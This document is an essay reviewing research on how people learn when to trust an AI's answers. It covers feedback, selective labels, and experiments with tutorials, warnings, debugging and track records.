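A run of 20 right answers is weak evidence about an AI's error rate. Such a run is only about 2.3 times as likely at a 1% error rate as at a 5% rate, so a user who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be about 70% sure of the lower one.

Small samples also tend to make rare events look rarer than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring on each draw. On average they see the event twice, but 392 of them see it once or never, and 323 see it more than twice. In the paper's experiment, people could sample two gambles as often as they liked before choosing one. They typically drew only 15 times in all, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true probability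 would suggest.

Learning an error region takes more than seeing one mistake. Suppose 10% of cases fall in a region where the AI is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 2% elsewhere. Its overall error rate is 5.8%. In 50 random cases with feedback, a user can expect five cases from the region and two errors among them, plus about one error from the other 45 cases. From these three mistakes, the user has to notice that two share a feature and the third is unrelated. About 13% of users will see no error from the region in 50 cases, and another 27% will see just one.

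A teacher who knows the region can show a user five cases from it, including two that the AI gets wrong. In ordinary use, the user would need about 50 cases to get the same evidence. But the five cases aren't representative, and a user who took them as typical would think the AI is wrong 40% of the time and might become wary of everything it produces. So the teacher has to say how common such cases are, or include cases from outside the region for contrast.

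Hogarth and colleagues suggest another way to make an environment kind, which is to let people watch the outcomes of a simulated process one after another. In earlier work by Hogarth and Soyer, people who did this gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. At ten seconds each, a new user could watch 300 of an AI's past answers in 50 minutes, with the right answer shown after each. They would see about 12 errors from the region, at their true frequency.

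### Outcomes that come late or never

Theoretical work on learning to use AI often assumes that the user always learns the right answer. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) models a person who has to learn how confident the AI must be before it is worth following. This threshold depends on the person's own confidence, so they have to learn a separate one for each level of their confidence. With five levels, 50 cases would leave about ten for each. But the person can learn a lot from every case, because once they know the right answer, they can work out how any other threshold would have done.

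In many jobs, people find out late whether a judgement was right. A doctor who accepts an AI's estimate of a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease will probably have forgotten it by the time the outcome is known. Kahneman and Klein note that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get ample feedback on their short-term judgements but delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term failures. They regard this mixture as a source of overconfidence. An AI user could likewise trust an AI's long-range forecasts too much because its quick factual answers have proved right.

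Feedback on only some cases makes an AI look more accurate than it is. If an AI errs 5% of the time and its user discovers one in five of its mistakes, the user sees an error in only 1% of uses. This is much like using an AI that errs 1% of the time and discovering every mistake.

The gaps are often systematic, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the bail example from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds the examples of loans, school and job admissions, and health care.

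*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that made very small loans. If the AI would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, repayment records showed whether the AI was right to predict a default. The company had no such record for loans that the AI would have made but the officer refused, so it couldn't check the AI's predictions for them.

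An officer who follows the AI's advice has a similar blind spot. Suppose 100 people apply for loans and 80 of them would repay. The AI recommends approving 70, of whom 66 repay and 4 default. It recommends rejecting 30, of whom 14 would have repaid. An officer who follows every recommendation sees outcomes only for the 70 approved loans, where the error rate is about 6%. The true rate across all 100 applicants is 18%, and nearly half of the rejections are wrong. The rejections are an error region that the officer would not discover by following the AI, however long they did so.

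To find out, the officer would have to lend to some of the people the AI rejects. If the officer lent to six of the 30 rejected applicants at random, about three would repay and about three would default. A bank might accept those losses, but a court could not release defendants at random to test its software. Lending only to the rejected applicants who look most promising would teach the officer little about the rest.

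Organisations can learn more than individuals can. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to be judged by humans with or without AI advice. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same mix of good and bad borrowers, so the unknown number of good borrowers cancels out when the organisation compares them. The organisation can therefore measure how much the advice improves human decisions, but it can only put limits on how well the AI would do alone. If 10% of all applicants were refused by officers but would have been accepted by the AI, those people might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the difference in error rate between officers and AI could lie anywhere in a range of 20 percentage points.

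People's own choices can also limit the evidence they get. Hogarth and colleagues discuss the "hot stove" effect, in which someone avoids an option after a bad experience and so never finds out that the experience was unusual. If an AI has a 5% error rate, about 14% of new users will get a mistake in their first three uses. Those who then stop using it keep their low opinion, while those who start with too high an opinion and continue have a chance to correct it.

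### Wrong answers in the feedback

Feedback can teach the wrong lesson when the reference answer is mistaken. Many reference answers in medicine are human opinions or rough substitutes for what people want to know. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, lists labels at high risk of bias, including those that depend on individual discretion and those that rely on proxies, such as the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needs.

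Mistakes in the reference answers matter more as the AI gets better. Suppose the reference answers to a yes-or-no question are wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the feedback marks it wrong in 23%, and about five in six of those are real errors. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the feedback marks it wrong in 6.8%, and fewer than three in ten of those are real errors. A user who studied every apparent failure of the more accurate AI would mostly be studying mistakes in the reference answers.

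If the AI learned from the same faulty labels, its errors would match those in the feedback and the user would see no disagreement. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) points out that no one can detect biased labels from observational data alone, and that finding them almost always requires domain experts. Even experts may disagree on questions such as whether a legal argument is persuasive.

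### An AI that changes

A user who gets feedback on five cases a week needs ten weeks to get feedback on 50. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the user then has about three weeks to apply what they learned before it may go out of date. An update can also introduce a new fault without warning.

Hogarth and colleagues accept that a changing environment can still be kind if people can infer the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. Users can rarely infer such a pattern from their experience of an AI's updates. Developers could help by announcing which kinds of error an update has reduced or introduced, though they may not know this themselves.

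### Why a more reliable AI is harder to learn about

As an AI improves, each user has fewer errors to learn from. In the earlier example, a user with complete feedback sees one error from the region in every 25 cases. If the region shrinks from 10% of cases to 1%, the user sees one in every 250 cases, which is nearly a year of work at five cases a week.

Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people also become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) reports early experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people without one. They missed 55% of the events the aid failed to report and followed nearly all of its wrong instructions. It also describes how automation in aviation weakened operators' skills through disuse. A person's own check is often the only quick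 source of feedback, so a user who stops checking, or can no longer do the task well enough to check, sees fewer of the errors that remain.

### Do rare errors matter?

For many uses, not knowing about rare errors does little harm. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time and each mistake costs £20 to fix. The expected loss is 20p per use, which is less than the cost of a two-minute check at almost any wage.

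Learning where the errors are also becomes less valuable as they become rarer. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time in a region and the user is wrong 20% of the time, the user can prevent two errors in every 100 cases by taking over there when the region holds 10% of cases, but only one in every 500 when it holds 1%. The value of the lesson falls as fast as the chance of learning it from experience. Kahneman and Klein also list highly predictable environments as a setting where algorithms outperform people, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

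This reply fails when a single error is very costly. If each error costs £200,000 instead of £20, the expected loss at a 1% error rate rises from 20p to £2,000 per use, but 82% of users still see no error in their first 20 uses. Those users cannot tell from experience that errors are so expensive.

Hertwig and colleagues tested a similar choice with small sums. People could accept a sure loss of 3 points, much like the effort of a routine check, or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Among people who read a description of the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by sampling. Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* (2024) that a description makes people oversensitive to rare outcomes at first, while feedback leads most of them to behave as if "it won't happen to me". Written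 warnings might therefore correct some of the complacency that comes from use, but they could also make people too cautious.

Rare errors also matter more when they cluster. An AI with a 1% error rate could be wrong half the time on 2% of cases and perfect on the rest. The average user would see few errors, but a specialist clinic whose patients mostly belong to that 2% would get wrong advice about nearly half of them. This doesn't show in the average error rate, which is why *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* recommends measuring performance separately for each subgroup.

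The errors in a cluster may also be spread across so many users that no one person sees enough of them to notice. If 200 clinicians each saw 50 cases, they would see an average of about two errors each from the region that holds 10% of cases, and two in five clinicians would see one or none. Pooling their records would give the hospital about 400 of these errors.

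## Online experiments: tutorials that show where an AI fails

A tutorial lasting a few minutes can show people AI errors that they might not see in months of ordinary use. To test whether this improves their decisions, several research groups have run experiments with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

### Teaching how the AI decides

Some tutorials teach the cues that an AI uses and leave people to judge when those cues mislead it. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, did this for fake hotel reviews. They used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 invented by crowd workers. A simple program that weighs each word separately classified reviews correctly 86% of the time. One of its cues was the word "Chicago", which is more common in the fake reviews, probably because people who never stayed at a hotel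 tend to name the city instead of particular places.

In these "model-driven" tutorials, people judged whether each of ten reviews was genuine or fake. After each one they saw the right answer, the program's answer and the ten words that most influenced the program's answer, with words that suggested a genuine review in green and words that suggested a fake one in red. Others read guidelines, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives, and one group got both the guidelines and the ten reviews. All 480 people in the experiment, including an untrained group, then judged 20 new reviews without help.

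Trained people got about 60% right. Accuracy was higher with each of the five tutorials than with no training, but the gain was statistically significant for only two. Ten examples picked by an algorithm to cover the program's main cues worked no better than ten random ones. People who got both guidelines and examples did no better than the rest, though 90% of them called the tutorial useful.

A second experiment gave everyone the combined tutorial. Accuracy rose to about 70% among people who also saw the coloured words during the test, still well below the program's. In a third experiment, tutorials helped again, but those based on a more accurate neural network (91%) helped less than those based on the simple program, so an AI's cues may become harder to teach as it improves.

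The program happened to be right about all ten tutorial examples, so nobody saw it fail. Lai and colleagues think that this kind of tutorial did not establish proper trust in the program, and that future tutorials should cover its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### Whether people draw the right lesson

Mozannar and colleagues built their 2021 tutorial around failures. They asked 150 crowd workers questions about Wikipedia passages and offered help from a simulated AI, which was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. The researchers deleted a helpful sentence from each passage to give people a reason to use the AI. People could answer a question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer.

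Fifty workers got the full lesson, with nine questions the greedy method had picked from nine different topics. After each question they learned the right answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two contrasting questions from the edge of the region and a list of the region's typical words. Then they wrote a rule in their own words, and their rules stayed on screen during the test.

Another 50 participants got a tutorial with highlighted words, much like the one for hotel reviews, but without the contrasting questions or the word list. The last 50 got no lesson, but unlike the taught groups, they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

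The test had 15 questions without feedback, and the AI was right on seven. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Group | Overall | Questions left to the AI | Questions people answered themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Highlighted-words tutorial | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
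| Full lesson | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Full lesson, wrote the right rules | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Full lesson, wrote wrong rules | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |

Overall, people who had the full lesson did about as well as people who had none. But only the group without the lesson could see the AI's answer and check it against the passage. The lesson may have helped about as much as seeing the answer did, or neither may have helped much. A group with no lesson and no visible answer would have shown which was true.

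The lesson didn't teach people when to hand a question over. The AI's answers were either right or worthless, so the middle column is the share of handed-over questions that the AI got right. Handing over questions at random would have scored 46.7. Even people who had written the right rules scored only 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7, so their choices may have been little better than random. Mozannar and colleagues noticed that these people often ignored their own rules. If they had handed over exactly the seven questions the AI could answer, and done as well on the other eight as they did on those they kept, they would have scored about 86 overall.

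The full lesson raised people's scores by 10 points on the questions they kept. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because the highlighted-words group also answered nine practice questions and showed no such gain. People who took the full lesson may have kept the questions they found easy, which would raise their scores even if they had learned nothing about the AI.

Only 25 of the 50 people worked out the right rules, even though the AI's strengths and weaknesses were very clear. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature. For example, some wrote that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. With the highlighted-words tutorial, only 14 of 50 people found the right rules.

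People who found the right rules scored about nine points higher than those who didn't. But people weren't randomly assigned to understand the lesson, and careful readers probably both write better rules and answer questions better, so the gap overstates what a clearer lesson would achieve.

### Giving people the rule

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested lessons that state the rule, using regions and descriptions from IntegrAI. In the main task, participants decided whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. The AI gave its answer, drew a box around any light it found and showed a confidence score.

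All participants first read a "human-AI card", a one-page summary of the system. It described the AI's inputs and outputs, where its training data came from, what its developers trained it to do, and the average accuracy of the AI and of people. It also listed the AI's accuracy on some types of case. For traffic lights, this was 90% on photos with more than five lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none.

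Those three figures are hard to use, because a person who knew how many lights a photo contained wouldn't need the AI. The card implies that the AI misses lights more often than it reports lights that aren't there. If about half the photos contain a light, its "no" is more likely to be wrong than its "yes". Few people would work that out unaided. Every group saw the card, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

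The lessons came next, one for each of ten regions, and each had the same steps:

1. The person judged a photo from the region with the AI's help.
2. The person found out whether they and the AI were right.
3. The person learned that the photo belonged to a larger group, and read a description of the group and advice to use or ignore the AI there. The screen also gave the accuracy of people and of the AI on the group, with more photos to browse.

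At the end, people repeated the lessons whose photos they had got wrong, as in some language-learning apps.

The researchers also tried a simpler tutorial, which stopped after step 2 and took its regions from another method. Some people saw recommendations during the test, meaning the screen showed the advice and description whenever a photo fell into a region. A second experiment used multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

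| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after the simpler tutorial | 80.4 | not tested |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.042). People who took the lessons also did better than either the AI or people alone, which teams of people and AI rarely do. They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photo compared with 7.8.

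The simpler tutorial produced a smaller gain, which was not statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the insight came from IntegrAI's regions rather than from familiarity with the task. The evidence for this is weak, because the two tutorials differed by 2.2 points with a margin of error of almost 4, and the simpler one lacked both the written rules and IntegrAI's regions. The experiment shows that a tutorial of this kind can work, but not which part of it matters.

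Adding recommendations after the lessons didn't help. The same people pressed the "use AI" button on 66.5% of photos when they saw recommendations and 25.5% when they didn't, and with recommendations their accuracy fell back to about the AI's own.

### Why the exam lessons failed

The lessons made no detectable difference on exam questions, with 74.4% correct after them and 75.0% without. The researchers had deliberately included five subjects in which GPT-3.5 did much worse than its average and five in which it did much better, so a shortage of weak spots was not the cause. But the experiment was fairly small, and its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4, so the lessons might have helped a little.

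Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons for the result and also suggest that the card had already helped the untaught group. The card can't be the main explanation, because the untaught traffic-light group also saw one and still had room to improve with the lessons.

One of their reasons is the 20-point gap between people and GPT-3.5. This is plausible, because ignoring GPT-3.5 in a subject where it is weak helps only people who do better than it there, and there are few such subjects when the average gap is large. People who reject its answer must also find the right one among the other three, which is harder than reversing a yes or no. The untaught group was already slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 alone, so a lesson in relying on it more had little to correct.

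The other reason is that GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which sometimes expressed uncertainty. One explanation noted that the question didn't specify which president it meant. Such remarks gave people information about the specific question, whereas the lessons covered only its subject. But the traffic-light AI also showed a confidence score for each case, and the lessons still helped. The researchers didn't test this reason, which they could have done by removing GPT-3.5's explanations for one group.

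Recommendations without lessons lowered exam accuracy by about 5 points, though the drop was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.101). They also added 6 seconds per question. If the drop was real, one possible cause is that some people were advised to ignore the AI on questions they couldn't answer either.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Newer models are much more accurate on exams like these, so lessons by subject probably help even less with them.

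### When a warning is enough

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested warnings shown during the task instead of a tutorial. 225 crowd workers classified hotel reviews, satellite photos or birds. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with the same AI plus a warning whenever an item came from one of two groups on which the AI performed poorly. A warning might state that the AI was 20% accurate on this type of review, or that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

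Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but it was weak on two other groups of five, getting two right in one and one in the other. The researchers told people it was 90% accurate, although it was right on 22 of the 30.

People with the AI and warnings did better than people without any AI on reviews (by about 14 points) and birds (by about 8). However, they did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without warnings. Each group had only about 25 people, so a modest benefit from the warnings could easily have gone undetected.

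Results for the groups where the AI was weak show more clearly that warnings help when people can already do the task themselves. For example, people without the AI could tell red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers fairly well. People with the AI but no warnings did significantly worse because they trusted its answers, and warnings brought people back to the level of those without the AI.

On reviews, warnings made no difference in the weak groups, which were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do once they doubted the AI. In principle, people warned that the AI is 20% accurate on a yes-or-no question should choose the opposite answer. Someone who reversed every AI answer in the weak groups and accepted all the others would have got 26 of 30 right. People who saw warnings were less accurate than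 the AI alone, which got 22 right.

On satellite photos, unlike on the exam questions, people were already about 90% accurate without help. They noticed most of the AI's mistakes themselves, so the warnings did not help overall. Across these tasks, teaching people where the AI fails seems to help when they are about as good as the AI but make different mistakes. This is based on only a few tasks, which also differ in other ways.

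Warnings did not clearly change accuracy on ordinary items. Cabrera and colleagues believe that warnings also help on these items, by making people more willing to follow an AI whose errors seem confined to known groups. But accuracy with and without warnings was almost identical on ordinary satellite photos and not significantly different on ordinary bird photos. The gap was larger on reviews, at about 7 points, but still not statistically significant.

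The warnings also had no measurable effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again, so a questionnaire would not have detected the improvement on woodpeckers.

### Debugging as training

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried to make people more critical of an AI by having them look for its mistakes. The study used the same hotel reviews and a neural network that was right 80% of the time in the main task. Participants judged each review on their own, then saw the AI's answer and its highlighted words, and gave a final answer. They did ten reviews this way, spent some time debugging, and did ten more.

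The debugging stage had eight reviews. For each one, people marked whether the AI's answer was right and corrected the colour of any highlighted word that seemed wrong. They then saw whether the AI's answer was right and which corrections they had missed. The AI was right on four reviews. Its highlights were informative on four, including two where its answer was wrong, so that people would learn not to treat a sensible explanation as proof of a right answer. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

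After debugging, people made worse decisions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong (RSR) | 0.64 | 0.61 |

They switched to the AI less often when it was right, and they didn't get better at keeping their own answer when it was wrong. This looks like the general wariness in the worked example at the start, which lowers accuracy when the AI is usually right. Debugging taught people that the AI makes mistakes, but it didn't give them a type of review they could describe and watch for.

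The size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues compared the change between the two sets of ten reviews across all four groups, including the control group, and found no significant differences. Some of the decline may therefore have had causes other than debugging. The session took 51 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, so people may have been tired.

The eight training reviews also misrepresented how often the AI fails. It was wrong on half of them, but on only one in five reviews in the main task. He and colleagues chose the 50% rate to encourage a critical attitude and to avoid revealing the AI's real accuracy. But people already underestimated the AI before debugging. They thought it had been right on about 6 of 10 reviews, when it had been right on 8, and debugging did not correct this. Users who underestimate an AI need to hear about its strengths as well as its failures.

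The order of the reviews may also matter. Among people who saw the AI's worst cases first, RAIR fell from 0.43 to 0.29. In the second set of ten reviews, 14 of the 60 people who had seen its best cases first got at least 80% right without simply copying the AI, compared with 9 of the 58 who had seen its worst cases first. These differences were not significant, but He and colleagues advise against opening a tutorial with the AI's weaknesses. A longer version of *To Err Is AI!* (2024) adds that people found debugging mentally demanding but not especially frustrating, and that their trust ratings fell only slightly.

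### Limits of crowd experiments

**Simulated AIs.** The woodpecker and Wikipedia experiments used invented AIs that did poorly on sharply defined groups of cases. Because researchers know the rule that defines these groups, they can check whether people learned it. But this design skips the problem of finding such groups in a real system, where their edges are blurrier. If only half of people can work out the rule when the AI is always right on some topics and always wrong on others, fewer would probably manage it with a real AI.

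Researchers have to include many AI failures in a short test, or most participants would never get to use what they learned. In the review task with warnings, a third of the items came from groups where the AI was weak, so someone who used the warnings perfectly would have beaten the AI by 13 points. If those groups had made up one item in 30, the gain would have been only 1.3 points, too small for an experiment of that size to detect. These experiments therefore can't show how much a tutorial would help in a workplace where the AI seldom fails.

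The crowd workers in these experiments earn a few dollars for a task whose result doesn't matter to them. In one study, He and colleagues excluded 90 of the 324 people they recruited for failing attention checks. A professional might pay closer attention, or might have formed habits that a short lesson wouldn't change. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that doctors and lawyers may notice an AI's failures more often than crowd workers do, or be less influenced by warnings. They also expect people to act more conservatively when a mistake has serious consequences. These differences could make a tutorial more or less useful in practice than it appears in online experiments.

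In all these experiments, people took the test within minutes of the lesson. In the Wikipedia experiment, many people didn't follow their own rules even with the rules in front of them. An employee may not meet a case from a region where the AI fails until weeks after the tutorial, and would then have to remember that the region exists, how to recognize it and what to do there.

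## Online experiments: outcome feedback and track records

Tutorial designers choose the lesson in advance, whereas people given feedback have to work it out from the AI's results. Outcome feedback lets them connect each error with the kind of case that caused it, while a track record gives only an overall figure, such as 80% correct.

Suppose an AI that reads invoices gets 80 of 100 right, and 18 of its 20 errors involve foreign currencies. A clerk who knows only the 80% figure can't tell which invoices to check. Seeing every outcome may help the clerk notice that most errors involve foreign currencies, but the clerk can still easily misjudge the overall rate. After 20 invoices, about one clerk in five would have seen 14 or fewer right answers, and another one in five 18 or more.

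### Learning an error boundary by trial

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied which kinds of AI error people can learn to anticipate from outcome feedback. Crowd workers played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and players judged whether each was defective. For each object, an AI called Marvin made a recommendation. Players could accept it or press a "compute" button that found the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players couldn't learn to do the task themselves and could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

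In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the player realised that colour didn't matter and made no more mistakes. Most of this player's errors came before round 45.

Players learned simple error patterns more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Their scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

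The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered even more. When Marvin was always right outside the error region and wrong on 70%, 85% or all of the cases inside it, the share of players making the best choice rose to 100% with practice. When it was wrong on 85% of cases inside the region and 15% outside, the share stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. With 15% errors outside the region, accepting a recommendation there earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so a player who always pressed "compute" gave up little.

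Real AI systems usually make some errors everywhere, so the unlearnable version is the most realistic. Each version had only 25 players, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove careless ones, which makes people look like better learners than they are. Every player got feedback, so the experiment can't show how much people would have learned without it.

People who learn when an AI fails can use that knowledge to prevent failures as well as to reject bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a simulated battle in which researchers had planted failures in the AI. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner so that the AI would attack again.

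### Stated and observed accuracy

Developers usually publish an accuracy figure from their own tests, and users later see how often the AI is right on their own cases. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how much weight people give each. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, and could change their answer after seeing a model's prediction.

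He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, report that without an accuracy figure, people's final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time, and people who had first disagreed with it switched in 30% of cases. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference. At 90% or 95%, agreement rose only to about 80%. On yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees with a 95%-accurate AI in only 80% of cases can be right at most 85% of the time, even if they reject all its errors.

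Halfway through, participants saw how accurate the model had been, and this cancelled the effect of its stated accuracy. People are right to prefer evidence from their own cases if those cases differ from the developer's tests. But a score from 20 cases is far less precise than one from thousands, so they can end up replacing a good estimate with one distorted by chance.

A stated accuracy figure might have little effect because people don't understand it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju tested this with 281 people who judged loan applications with an AI that was 75% accurate. Some saw an analogy comparing its accuracy with something more familiar. The analogies raised some ratings of trust but did not help people rely on the AI more appropriately, even those who were poor with numbers. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw analogies from several subject areas, had the same result.

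The researchers suspect that people under-relied on the AI because they overestimated their own ability, which would explain why a clearer figure didn't help. A person who understands that the AI is right 75% of the time, but wrongly believes their own accuracy is 85%, has good reason to ignore it. The experiments didn't settle this, and the researchers leave it for further study.

In an earlier experiment by Green and colleagues, which He, Buijsman and Gadiraju describe, people estimated risks for loans and for defendants awaiting trial. Outcome feedback after each decision had mostly no effect, and people did not judge their own accuracy well or adjust to the AI's accuracy. One likely reason is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a risk estimate was right. If an AI puts the risk of default at 20% and the borrower defaults, the estimate may still have been right.

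### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

When people don't learn the outcome, they may judge an AI by whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three experiments that tested this with the same speed-dating task.

In the first experiment, 301 crowd workers made 20 predictions that an earlier group had felt confident about. Each worker's model was right on 14 of the 20, but the models differed in how often they agreed with the popular answer. The workers never learned the right answers. They then made ten harder predictions, on which all the models gave the same advice.

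People followed a model more on the harder predictions if it had previously agreed with them more often. Those at the highest level of agreement switched to the model's answer more often than those at the lowest, by about half a standard deviation. The difference appeared both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so agreement raised trust without helping people to spot errors.

Agreement was also a poor guide to which model could help. The popular answer was right on 14 of the 20 predictions and wrong on the other six, which gives these figures:

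| Predictions on which the model shared the popular answer | Model right | Popular answer right | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| 14 of 20 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| 20 of 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People put the most trust in the model that always agreed with the crowd. It made exactly the same mistakes as the crowd, so people could learn nothing from it. They put the least trust in the model that agreed least, which was right on all six predictions where most people were confidently wrong.

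In the second experiment, after the first 20 predictions, 466 people saw that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those predictions. People with the more accurate model then relied on it more, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect of its own. At 80% accuracy, people whose model had often disagreed with them relied on it slightly more than the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

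Lu and Yin suggest that these people concluded they were bad at the task, which would be a reasonable inference. On yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees with an 80%-accurate AI half the time can be right on at most 70% of them, while someone who agrees with it 80% of the time could be right on anywhere from 60% to 100%.

The third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on answers they felt sure of lowered people's reliance on it only if they had also felt sure of the answers on which they agreed. This finding is less secure because the groups turned out to differ in how often they agreed with the model, and the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

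### Feedback on a language model's advice

Jones and colleagues tested outcome feedback on advice given in conversation. In their first three experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. On the fifth it always argued against the student's answer. With feedback, students learned the right answer after each conversation.

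In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. Among the 123 students with feedback, 95% ended up agreeing with a model that had been right four times, 80% with one that had been right twice and 61% with one that had always been wrong. Among the 128 students without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model's advice was always wrong. Some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint with the model's answer. The table shows how many accepted the wrong answer.

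| Form of advice | Feedback given | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Feedback protected people from a model with a bad record, but it made them more likely to accept the first mistake of a model with a good one. After conversations, 67% accepted that mistake with feedback, compared with 38% without it. A doctor who has seen an AI's diagnoses confirmed many times may also be more likely to accept a wrong one.

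This looks like a change in overall trust. In the first experiment, half of the advice on the fifth question was right. Students with feedback accepted 76% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. The assistant's errors had no pattern, so students could learn how good it was in general but not how to tell when its advice was wrong.

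Hints had a smaller effect than conversations overall, but feedback on past hints still changed how people treated the next one. Jones and colleagues think people may learn how reliable an advisor's answers are, as they would with a thermometer, without building rapport through conversation. In the third experiment, the main test of whether a good record matters more in conversation than with hints showed no clear difference.

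Four questions are also very few. A model guessing on two-option questions would get all four wrong one time in 16, so students couldn't be sure a bad run would continue. This may explain why 61% of unsure students still sided with a model that had been wrong every time.

The design probably understates how well people without feedback can judge an AI in daily life. Students were confidently right on half of the first four questions and confidently wrong on the other half, and every model agreed with them on two of the four. This removed the cue that Lu and Yin's participants used, which was how often the model agreed with their confident answers. In a subject that people know well, their confident answers are mostly right, so an AI that contradicts them is often wrong. Even in this design, students resisted some false claims at first. On the first question of the first two experiments, before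 the model had any record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

### Giving up on an AI after it errs

If feedback changes overall trust, a single visible mistake could make people abandon a good system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In five studies, people watched a statistical model, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. People who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

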